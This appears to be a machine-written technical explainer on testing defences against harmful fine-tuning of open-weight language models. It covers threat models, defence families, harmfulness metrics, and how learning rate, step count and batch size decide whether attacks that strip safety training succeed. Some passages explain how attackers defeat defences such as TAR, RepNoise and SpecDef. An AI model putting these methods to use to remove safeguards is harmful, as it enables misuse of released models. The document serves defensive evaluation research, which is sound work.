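# Testing fine-tuning defences across learning rates and step counts, and plotting the results

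## Fine-tuning defences and how they are tested

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can run the model and change it. Examples include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Before release, the developer usually gives the model safety training, which uses sample refusals and human judgements of its answers to teach it to decline requests for help with things like fraud and weapons. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further to try to make it answer those requests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of extra training can remove ordinary refusals, and that moderation and access controls stop applying once the weights are public.

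A fine-tuning defence is a change a developer makes to a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or takes more effort. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, but how well they work is in dispute, and much of the dispute is about testing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites an observation by Stephen Casper and colleagues that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside teams that attacked the defences put the state of the art at several hundred steps.

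### The vocabulary of training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. One step is one update of the weights against the gradient, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, write in its simplest form as

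$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps and $L$ for the loss. The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, and it scales every update. Practical optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient weight by weight, using a running record of earlier gradients, but the learning rate still sets the overall size of the move.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran an attack in *A Few Steps Further* that illustrates most of the other terms. They fine-tuned models on 9,000 harmful examples with a batch size (the number of examples used in each step) of eight. One epoch, a full pass through the data, therefore took 1,125 steps, and the whole run of three epochs took 3,375. The learning rate followed a schedule, rising from zero over the first 337 steps (the warm-up) and then falling along a cosine curve. The learning rate quoted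 for a run like this is the peak of the schedule, and most steps use a lower rate.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that add a correction to them, which takes far less memory. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples.

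### What the attacker may do

The defender acts once, before releasing the model. The attacker is whoever then fine-tunes the released weights to remove the safeguard, which in a test is the evaluator. The attacker chooses the data, training objective, optimiser, learning rate and schedule, and decides when to stop. Zloczower and colleagues stress this asymmetry. The defender cannot strengthen the defence in response to a longer attack, because the attacker decides how long to train after the defender has finished.

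This order of moves rules out some classes of defence. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act: during safety training before release, during later fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. The last two need somebody in charge of the fine-tuning, such as a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers. Nobody has that control over a downloaded file, so the developer can rely only on defences built into the weights before release.

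*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has plenty of harmful examples but too little computing power to train a comparable model from scratch. No defence of this kind matters against an attacker who could do that. The paper distinguishes two levels of resistance. Under strong resistance, harmfulness stays below a threshold the defender has chosen, however many steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, the attacker gets past the threshold, but only after some minimum number of steps, ideally more than the attacker has the computing power to run. *Representation Noising* (2024), a later paper on a defence called RepNoise, adopts weak resistance as its goal and tries to make the smallest number of steps in a successful attack as large as possible. Any experiment ends at some step, so an experiment alone can establish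 only weak resistance.

The same framework also includes conditions that protect ordinary users. The defended model should keep its general abilities and resist harmful data that the defender never saw. Ideally, it should also remain trainable on harmless tasks, because otherwise people with innocent purposes would have a reason to remove the defence.

The attacker also needs the model to remain capable, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its fluency or its grasp of chemistry is of little use. Zloczower and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the resulting model is both harmful and capable. Hossain and colleagues apply a similar rule because they found that, without one, the highest harmfulness scores can go to models too damaged to give practical help.

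### Two strategies, fifteen defences

A defender can try to prevent either half of that result. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or 2026, and sorted them by the half they target.

Twelve of the fifteen defences are anchoring defences, which are meant to make harmful training ineffective on the released model. With Booster, for example, developers use safety training to simulate one step on harmful data, compute how far the loss on harmful answers falls, and penalise that fall.

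Self-destruction defences allow harmful training to proceed but are meant to make the model's general ability collapse along with it. CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but its developers then train the resulting model to answer everyday dialogue with a fixed error token. The attacker might get a compliant model that can no longer hold a conversation. The other two defences of this kind are SEAM and SDD, though SEAM doesn't fit the category perfectly because it also trains refusals.

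Zloczower and colleagues also sorted the defences by the form of the loss that the developer minimises. Every one of these losses contains a standard part, which rewards refusals on harmful prompts and good answers on benign ones. What differs is the extra term, and in each of the four templates that term stands in for the future attacker. (Activations, in the table, are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.)

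| Template | What the extra term trains for | Defences | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behaviour survives the worst small disturbance of the weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Disturbances up to a fixed size |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text carry little that training could exploit | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) | The activations present when the developer applied the defence |
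| Look-ahead | The model has some wanted property after a simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) | An attack of one step, or of a set number of steps |
| Coupling trap | Progress on harmful data damages ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD | The link as trained, for as long as it lasts |

A few of these placements are debatable. LoX involves no training; it takes the weight change that safety training produced and extends it in the same direction. The authors' tables list AntiDote under the robust basin, but their text describes it among the look-ahead methods. Other researchers divide the field differently. *Safety Anchor* (2026), for instance, groups defences by whether they constrain the parameters, the gradients or the internal representations. The four templates are more useful to an evaluator because they show which attacker each developer had in mind.

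The attacker that a defence is trained against is always limited. Vaccine trains the model against perturbations of bounded size, and TAR trains it against simulated attacks of a set length. SEAM trains the gradients on harmful and benign data to oppose each other at the released weights, so that lowering one loss raises the other. Nothing enforces these properties after release, and Zloczower and colleagues infer that with enough steps an attacker will move the weights out of the region where the protection applies.

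This argument is good but isn't a proof, because neural networks sometimes keep a trained property well outside the conditions of training, and nothing in the four templates rules that out. The inference is therefore a prediction that needs testing. The survey tested it on six of the fifteen defences, in 72 attack runs. Every attacked model ended more harmful than it began, though one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. None of the six defences came from the information-removal template. Some support also comes from outside the survey. Nguyen and colleagues built BECON, a newer anchoring defence that flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, and they concede that it "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

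### The shape of a test

A test follows the threat model's order of defence, attack and evaluation. The evaluator first scores the defended model for harmfulness and capability (how well it does ordinary tasks), then fine-tunes it on harmful data under stated settings and scores it again on both. It is better still to save copies of the model during fine-tuning, known as checkpoints, and score each one. The scoring prompts must not appear in the attack data. Zloczower and colleagues used the same 1,000 held-out harmful prompts and 600 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning at every checkpoint.

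The evaluator then repeats the same fine-tuning runs on an undefended control, which is the same model without the defence. Suppose the defended model scores 0.1 for harmfulness after 500 steps. If the control also scores 0.1, the attack was weak, and the defended model's low score is not evidence that the defence works. If the control scores 0.5, the defence has made a difference, at least at 500 steps. If both models score 0.5 after 3,000 steps, the defence no longer makes a difference.

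### What a harmfulness score measures

Papers on fine-tuning defences report harmfulness under several names, and the numbers are not interchangeable. Three sources turn up again and again.

StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, scores how useful an answer is to someone who asked a forbidden question. A second language model acts as judge. It decides whether the answer is a refusal and grades how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, which the authors rescale to run from 0 to 1. The score is then

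$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer with grades of 4 and 3 gets 0.625. By design, a compliant but nonsensical answer gets 0, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human raters on 1,361 answers. The common method of searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, whereas the StrongREJECT judge had an average bias of about 0.01 and a typical error of about 0.08 per answer. Those answers came from jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying), mostly on models with their safety training intact, so applying the judge to fine-tuned models involves some extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer in less than an hour, so a high score shows willingness and basic competence but is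 very little evidence of rare expertise.

BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 333,963 question-and-answer pairs. Paid workers marked each pair safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism, and agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time. Ji and colleagues also trained a moderation model on these labels. A "harmful score" in this literature is often the percentage of answers that this model flags, as it is in Nguyen and colleagues' work. Because each answer is either flagged or not, an offensive remark raises the score as much as a workable plan. BeaverTails also supplies attack data and test prompts, so a mention of it doesn't always mean that its moderation model scored the answers. For example, Zloczower and colleagues train on BeaverTails examples and ask BeaverTails questions, but score the answers with StrongREJECT.

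WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are close to dangerous material but do not contain it. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The first version had 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668, including 1,273 on biology. Four recent models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86% on the biology part, and the evaluators saw almost no refusals. WMDP suits defences that try to erase knowledge, such as the main version of TAR, which is meant to keep accuracy near 25% while an attacker tries to restore it. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but a high score does not show that it could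 put the steps together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that a forced choice among four options does not reveal whether the model would help anyone in conversation.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Qi and colleagues distinguish two claims about whether a defence works. The average-case claim is that someone who fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose will probably not break its safeguards by accident. The worst-case claim is that no adversary can remove them. A defence might make removal harder for the typical attacker and still add nothing in the worst case, if one easy method works.

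Taken literally, the worst-case claim covers every possible change to the weights, including changes made without fine-tuning, such as deleting selected weights. No one can test them all. Qi and colleagues suggest following the example of security ratings for safes, which cover only specified attacks. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives, and buyers know what protection it certifies.

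The RepNoise and TAR papers both state limits of this sort. The RepNoise paper reports that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, within a moderate range of learning rates. The TAR paper claims resistance to 28 test attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, for up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues kept to the same threat models and found that small changes to the set-up could defeat both defences.

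The two claims also need different evidence. An average over many plausible runs suits the average-case claim, but it can hide a successful attack that matters for the worst case. An attacker needs only one harmful and capable model and can discard the failed runs, so a single run that produces such a model refutes a worst-case claim at its budget. Even a hundred failed runs support the claim only to the extent that the evaluator searched for successful attacks.

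## Why the outcome depends on learning rate and number of steps

An attack run can fail because the defence works, or because the evaluator picked a learning rate at which the run could not succeed in the steps allowed. A loss with a single weight is enough to show how the second kind of failure happens.

### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

Suppose the harmful loss depends on one weight $\theta$ and forms a parabola with its lowest point at $\theta^*$:

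$$L(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ is the curvature, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the sides steeper. The gradient is $\lambda(\theta - \theta^*)$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (1 - \eta\lambda)(\theta_t - \theta^*)$$

Each step multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor. After $t$ steps the distance is $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times the starting distance, and the attacker gets down to a tenth of it after

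$$t = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - \eta\lambda)}$$

steps, rounded up. (If the factor is negative, its absolute value goes into the logarithm.) When $\eta\lambda$ is small, the result is close to $2.3/(\eta\lambda)$, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps, and so does halving the curvature. The target of a tenth is arbitrary. Another target would change the 2.3 and nothing else.

The learning rate also has an upper limit. If $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative and the weight overshoots the minimum at every step, but it still gets closer each time. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, every overshoot is bigger than the one before and the run diverges. The stability limit is therefore $\eta = 2/\lambda$, which is lower for a steeper loss.

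### A defence that flattens the loss

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the attack on the undefended model takes 230 steps. If a defence cuts $\lambda$ to 0.1, the same attack takes 2,302 steps. An evaluator who stops at 1,000 steps finds that the defended model still has 37% of the distance to go, while the undefended control finished at step 230, so the defence appears to hold.

An attacker who raises the learning rate to 0.1 needs 230 steps again. The higher rate takes no extra compute per step, and training remains stable because flattening the loss also raised the stability limit from 2 to 20. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same argument against defences that simply reduce curvature in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*: a flatter loss permits larger stable learning rates.

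### A defence that adds a steep direction

Real models have billions of weights, and their curvature differs from one direction to another. Suppose a second defence leaves the harmful direction at $\lambda = 1$ but adds another direction with $\lambda = 1{,}000$. The learning rate now has to stay below 0.002. At the old rate of 0.01, each step multiplies any displacement along the steep direction by $-9$, so an error of one millionth grows past 1 in seven steps. At $\eta = 0.001$ the steep direction no longer diverges, but the harmful direction again needs 2,302 steps.

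This time the attack stays slow even with a better learning rate. Just under the stability limit, it still takes about 1,150 steps, and no fixed learning rate does much better with plain gradient descent. In general, the minimum number of steps is about 1.15 times the ratio of the steepest curvature to the curvature in the harmful direction. A defence that flattens all directions equally doesn't change that ratio, which is why the attacker could undo the first defence so easily.

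This result assumes a fixed learning rate. On this toy loss, an attacker who knew both curvatures could finish in two steps, one at a rate of 1 and one at 0.001, because a step at rate $1/\lambda$ removes all the distance along the direction with curvature $\lambda$. Nobody knows a real model's curvatures that precisely, but a learning rate schedule can still sometimes succeed when no fixed rate can.

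The table gives the steps needed to reach a tenth of the starting distance.

| Learning rate | Undefended (λ = 1) | Flattened (λ = 0.1) | Steep direction added (λ = 1 and 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 230,258 | 23,025 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 23,025 | 2,302 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 2,302 | diverges |
| 0.1 | 22 | 230 | diverges |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | diverges |
| 3 | diverges | 7 | diverges |

The last row shows that the flattened model trains fastest at a learning rate that ruins the undefended control, so a sweep whose range is set using the control could miss that rate.

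For a budget of $T$ steps, the attack succeeds at learning rates roughly between $2.3/(\lambda_{\text{harmful}} T)$ and $2/\lambda_{\text{steepest}}$. More steps lower the bottom edge of this window but don't change the top edge. For the steep defence, the window is empty at 1,000 steps. At 2,500 steps it runs from about 0.0009 to 0.002, so a sweep in factors of ten would include a rate inside it only by chance. Depending on which edges the tested rates straddle, the same kind of test can show that a defence fails only above some learning rate, only below one, or only inside a window.

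### Both edges in real models

Rosati and colleagues tested ten published defences against relearning dangerous biology. They fine-tuned each defended model on WMDP questions for up to 510 steps, at peak learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and counted the steps until accuracy on held-out questions passed 60%. At $10^{-6}$, seven of the nine defences with a result at that rate kept accuracy from passing 60%, while an undefended Llama model passed it in 93 steps. At $8 \times 10^{-6}$, all nine failed within 90 steps on average, so an evaluator who tested only the lowest rate would have reported seven successes.

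The top edge shows up in Rosati and colleagues' image experiments. They started with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from which an earlier procedure had erased Van Gogh's style, and the attack tried to teach it the style again. They compared IMMA, an earlier defence, with SpecDef, their own, which adds steep directions. The score is the percentage by which the defended model's images resemble Van Gogh references less than the undefended model's do after the attack. On one of their three similarity measures, IMMA scored 61% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but 7% at $10^{-4}$ and −6% at $10^{-3}$. SpecDef at a moderate setting scored better at higher learning rates, with −8% at $10^{-6}$, 33% at $10^{-5}$ and 69% at $10^{-3}$.

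SpecDef's scores at low learning rates are hard to interpret. A score near zero means the two models ended up alike, which would also happen if neither relearned anything.

### What Adam changes

Most attackers don't use plain gradient descent. Adam and its variant AdamW keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of the squared gradient ($v$), and change the weight by

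$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

If a defence multiplies every gradient by 0.1, both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink to a tenth and their ratio stays the same. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero and matters only if gradients get almost that small. The flattening defence from the example therefore achieves practically nothing against an attacker who uses Adam, even at the original learning rate.

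The cancellation is complete only if the gradient shrinks by the same factor throughout the run. If the gradient is tiny at release and grows later, $v$ still reflects the tiny values for a while, so the steps are too large. Adam also can't restore a signal that has become small compared with the noise. Each gradient comes from a handful of examples, and when the differences between examples outweigh what they have in common, the positive and negative values largely cancel in $m$ but not in $v$.

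Adam rescales each weight separately, which helps it handle steepness that belongs to individual weights but helps much less if the steepness appears only when many weights move together. Rosati and colleagues use this to explain SpecDef's effect on optimisers of this type. They trained a small network to separate two interleaved spirals of points and searched for Adam's best learning rate before and after applying SpecDef. The best rate fell from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$, and accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data dropped from 81% to 65%.

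### The summed learning rate

Because Adam divides out the size of the gradient, the learning rate directly limits how far a weight can travel. A weight usually moves by less than $\eta$ in one step. With the standard settings the worst case is about $7\eta$, when gradients suddenly grow. Over a whole run, each weight therefore moves by at most roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

ignoring weight decay, a slight extra pull towards zero. For plain gradient descent, the limit on the total movement is this sum multiplied by the largest gradient along the way.

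The sum makes runs with different settings easier to compare. Five thousand steps at a constant $10^{-5}$ and 500 steps at $10^{-4}$ both add up to 0.05, so a claim of resistance to 5,000 steps means very little without the learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues ran their 3,375-step attack at peak rates of $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. If their cosine schedule ended at zero, the sums are about 0.017, 0.051 and 0.169. The slowest run would have needed ten times as many steps to match the fastest. (With LoRA, which they used, the limit applies to the small added matrices.)

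The relearning experiment can test how much the sum explains. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW with a linear warm-up over the first tenth of the run. If the learning rate then fell linearly to zero at step 510, their step counts give the sums below, in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Peak learning rate | Undefended: steps (sum) | TAR: steps (sum) | RepNoise: steps (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 (6.6) | not in 510 (26) | not in 510 (26) |
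| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 (4.4) | 126 (47) | 40 (7.8) |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 (3.1) | 76 (40) | 30 (7.1) |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 (3.9) | 66 (40) | 30 (8.8) |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 (2.9) | 66 (121) | 33 (32) |

These numbers are rough because the researchers scored each model only every ten steps and some results varied a lot between seeds. Still, for the undefended model, the sum varies only about twofold while the learning rate varies thirtyfold, so the sum predicts success much better than either setting alone.

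TAR fits the same pattern through most of the range. Three of the attacks succeeded at a sum between 40 and 47, but the run at $10^{-6}$ ended at 26, so TAR may have seemed to resist it only because the run was too short. TAR did have a real effect, since the attacker needed about ten times the sum that worked on the undefended model, but reaching that sum at a sensible learning rate took fewer than 80 steps.

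RepNoise doesn't fit this pattern. A sum of 26 wasn't enough at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, although 7 to 9 was enough at somewhat higher rates. Something other than distance limited the slow run, and the quadratic picture doesn't obviously explain it.

### The theory of convergence-rate control

Rosati and colleagues turned the idea of a steep direction into a general theory, which they call convergence-rate control. Their central quantity is the smoothness constant $L$, the smallest number for which

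$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

holds for all weights $x$ and $y$. For a quadratic, $L$ is just the largest curvature. For a network it is at least as large as the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. (A matrix's largest singular value is the most that it can stretch any vector.)

A standard result gives the number of gradient descent steps that guarantees a gradient no larger than $\epsilon$ somewhere along the way (here $\epsilon$ is a target, not Adam's constant):

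$$k = \frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a faster method by Yurii Nesterov needs a number of steps that grows with $\sqrt{L}$. A defender who wants to slow training could look for bad local minima, move the weights further from the harmful solution, or raise the curvature, $L$. Rosati and colleagues reject the first option because such minima are rare and hard to find, and the second because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, which leaves the third.

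The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, and raising $L$ increases that number. But an attack may need fewer steps, so the formula doesn't prove that raising $L$ slows every attack on a particular model. The arithmetic above does prove this for a quadratic with a fixed learning rate, but for a real network the evidence has to come from experiments.

The theory's main definition covers any change to a model that meets two conditions. The largest singular value of the Hessian must be at least some chosen constant $c$, and the model's outputs must stay the same up to a small error. The authors call this a lower-max spectral reparameterization. They then prove that the curvature has a floor which depends on the weights:

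$$\sigma_1(H) \ge q \, s_A \, s_C \, \sigma_1(B)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ denotes the largest singular value of a matrix, and $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices. $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of the two matrices that multiply $B$ in one block of the Hessian, and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the three matrices align. A defender who scales up $B$ raises the lower bound. If the alignment is poor, $q$ approaches zero and the bound becomes uninformative, so the choice of layer matters.

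SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ in five layers of a Llama model, every relearning run diverged at all five learning rates, usually by the first check at step 10. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed even at far larger factors. Divergence means that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. The paper counts this as a success for the defence because the attacker is left with a broken model.

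Smaller factors sped up the attack instead. In a harmful fine-tuning attack at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the undefended model took 293 steps to pass 60% on Rosati and colleagues' harmfulness measure. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the runs stopped after 33 steps on average with harmfulness at 67%, and at least one of the three seeds had diverged. Rosati and colleagues attribute the speed-up to larger gradients. Under Adam, a more likely reason is that each weight still moves by about one learning rate per step, but the same movement now changes the output more. Either way, more curvature speeds up an AdamW attack until the run becomes unstable, rather than slowing it steadily.

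The defence also relies on the attacker having no usable learning rate below the stability limit. The suggested procedure is to find the smallest effective rate by experiment and set $\alpha$ from it. In the relearning tests, no rate below $10^{-6}$ worked within 510 steps. But a run of 510 steps at a peak of $10^{-7}$ has a summed learning rate of only $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, which is less than the undefended model needed at any rate in the table, so the apparent minimum could be partly due to the step limit. A true minimum does exist, because computers store weights with limited precision and a small enough update leaves them unchanged, but an evaluator would need longer runs to find it.

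*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the idea as a lock against fine-tuning on any task, and compared it with digital rights management. The 2026 paper lists blocking fine-tuning on every task as a limitation. A developer who uses SpecDef gives up the condition that a defended model remain trainable for harmless purposes.

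### What an attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues assume that the training data are bounded and that components other than the weight matrices, such as activation functions, can't amplify their inputs or derivatives much. Under those assumptions, they prove that a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. They also prove that an attacker can reverse such a change, which limits the defence. If the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers is $M$, the attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, again without changing the output.

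So the attacker needs a larger model. In tests on a model with 360 million parameters, which SpecDef had already more than doubled in size, undoing $\alpha = 100{,}000$ took about four times as many parameters again, and undoing $\alpha = 10$ million took about ten times as many. The time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A budget measured only in steps would leave out nearly all of this increase in model size and training time.

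The theorem gives an amount of effort that is enough for an attacker to succeed, though an easier attack may exist. The authors think this is unlikely in general, but they concede that SpecDef itself isn't hidden and that an attacker who recognises the added layers could reverse it more directly. They conclude that convergence-rate control can help prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but can't provide security against a determined attacker.

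It is less clear how far this result applies to other defences. The main text extends it to any method that works by maximising the attacker's training time, while the claim in the appendix is rightly more cautious. The weights of earlier defended models, including RepNoise and TAR, had singular values much like those of the undefended model. Those defences weren't raising curvature, so a proof about undoing raised curvature doesn't rule them out.

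### Where the quadratic picture fails

Unlike a quadratic, a network's loss has curvature that varies from place to place. Zloczower and colleagues suggest that an anchoring defence might work by placing the released model on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss, with a steeper slope further on, though they don't claim that every anchoring defence works this way. An attack on such a model would make little progress at first and then a lot. On a quadratic, most of the progress comes early. In the first example, the first 230 steps cover 90% of the distance and the next 230 only another 9%. An evaluator who expects that shape will wrongly conclude from a flat early curve that the attack has stalled for good.

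There is some evidence for this explanation. In runs where RepNoise and two other defences held, Rosati and colleagues saw the gradient become small and the loss stop changing. They then took seven defences that had held for 510 steps, modestly raised the curvature of the defended models without changing their outputs, and repeated the attack. Six of the seven failed within 200 steps on average, and TAR gave mixed results, with at least one run diverging. A flat stretch could explain why RepNoise resisted the slow run in the table above. Rounding alone is a poor explanation, because the undefended model learned well at the same learning rate.

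The parabola also leaves out noise in the gradient. Rosati and colleagues averaged each gradient over more examples, which made little difference for most defences. The exception was Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its original training data. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the ordinary attack didn't reach the target, but with larger batches it passed 60% in around 200 steps. An evaluator looking only at the learning rate and number of steps could not have told what was wrong with the first attack.

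The largest stable learning rate is fixed for a quadratic loss, but for a network it changes with the weights. A step that is too large can move the weights to a flatter region of the loss, where the same learning rate is stable. A jump in the loss, like the spike that evaluators observed in TAR, is therefore not enough to rule out a learning rate. The evaluator has to keep training to see whether the loss comes back down.

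## Deciding how long the attack should run

Every attack run has to stop somewhere, so every test has an attack budget, the amount of resources the evaluator assumes an attacker will use. Many papers take their budget from an earlier paper or base it on whatever hardware was available. To justify the budget, an evaluator needs to measure it in terms of something attackers can run out of and give a reason for stopping at that point.

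### Units of budget

Most papers measure an attack's length in steps, but a step can contain any number of examples. Zloczower and colleagues ran 3,375 steps with eight examples in each, so their attack processed 27,000 examples. An attack of 1,000 steps with 64 examples in each processes 64,000, which is more than twice as many in less than a third of the steps.

The number of examples processed also includes repeats. The 27,000 examples were 9,000 distinct ones, each used three times. The supply of distinct examples can limit an attacker, because somebody has to write or collect them. How many an attacker needs depends on what the defence removed. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by Wen and colleagues, cites a finding that ten harmful question-and-answer pairs can be enough to make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests.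 But ten examples would not be enough to teach a model virology that it never learned.

An example can be one line or several pages, so tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) measure the quantity of data better. Tokens also lead directly to compute. For full fine-tuning, a standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens processed and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations. LoRA needs about $4ND$, since it skips the gradients for the frozen weights. Multiplying the hardware time by a rental price gives money, to which a real attacker would have to add the cost of data, labour and failed runs.

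The choice of unit can change a comparison a lot. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data they had filtered to remove dangerous biology, then attacked them by fine-tuning on biology papers. The table compares their longest attack with that of Zloczower and colleagues, who cut every example off at 512 tokens. The compute figures come from the approximation above.

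| Unit | Zloczower and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,375 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Examples processed | 27,000 | 160,000 | 6 |
| Distinct examples | 9,000 | 80,000 | 9 |
| Tokens | at most 14 million | 305 million | at least 22 |
| Compute (operations) | at most 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | at least 28 |

A reader who sees only the step counts would think the second attack was three times as big, when it was nearer thirty.

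The summed learning rate doesn't belong in this table. It helps predict whether an attack will succeed, but it doesn't measure the resources an attack requires, since an attacker can raise it tenfold without using any more of them.

An evaluator should report steps, batch size, distinct examples and tokens, so that a reader can work out other measures. The limit itself is easier to defend in compute or money than in steps, because an attacker can run out of compute or money. Token counts need some care because they depend on both the text included and the model. Zloczower and colleagues plot their results against completion tokens, which cover the harmful answers but not the questions. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same 9,000 examples give a different count for Llama than for Qwen.

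### How long earlier tests ran

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to recover dangerous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion weights. For each paper, they list the most steps, the largest batch and the most distinct examples used in any experiment. The maximum number of steps was 20 or fewer in four of the ten, and the median maximum was about 450. The maximums range from eight steps, in Hu and colleagues' paper, to 3,000, in Łucki and colleagues'.

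The table below shows a selection, along with the attacks from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025). Each paper's three maxima may come from different runs, so the last column is only an upper limit on the number of examples any one run processed.

| Attacks by | Most steps | Largest batch | Most distinct examples | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
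| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 15 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The TAR paper | 500 | 128 | 54,258 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues took three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues but processed at most a twentieth as many examples. The step count in the TAR row looks too low, since the TAR paper claims resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

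Che and colleagues tested methods for unlearning, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. They attacked every method successfully, and fine-tuning was among the most effective attacks. If their longest fine-tuning run was 16 steps, then 16 steps were enough to undo unlearning and they didn't need a longer run to prove it, so the small numbers aren't a sign of careless work. Anyone who claims that a defence holds does need to run long attacks.

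O'Brien and colleagues made such a claim. They attacked each model in four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, making two passes through their set of biology papers at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had much less knowledge of dangerous biology than the unfiltered model, whereas defences that other researchers had applied to finished models typically failed within several hundred steps.

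Even so, the 10,000-step figure doesn't apply to other attacks. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models with larger batches, it passed their 60% threshold in around 200 steps. Their training data may explain part of the difference, because they used multiple-choice questions of the same kind as the test, while O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues also defeated all of their own models by fine-tuning them and then putting a passage containing the answer into the prompt, which exposed a weakness that more steps would not have revealed.

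### Justifying an upper limit

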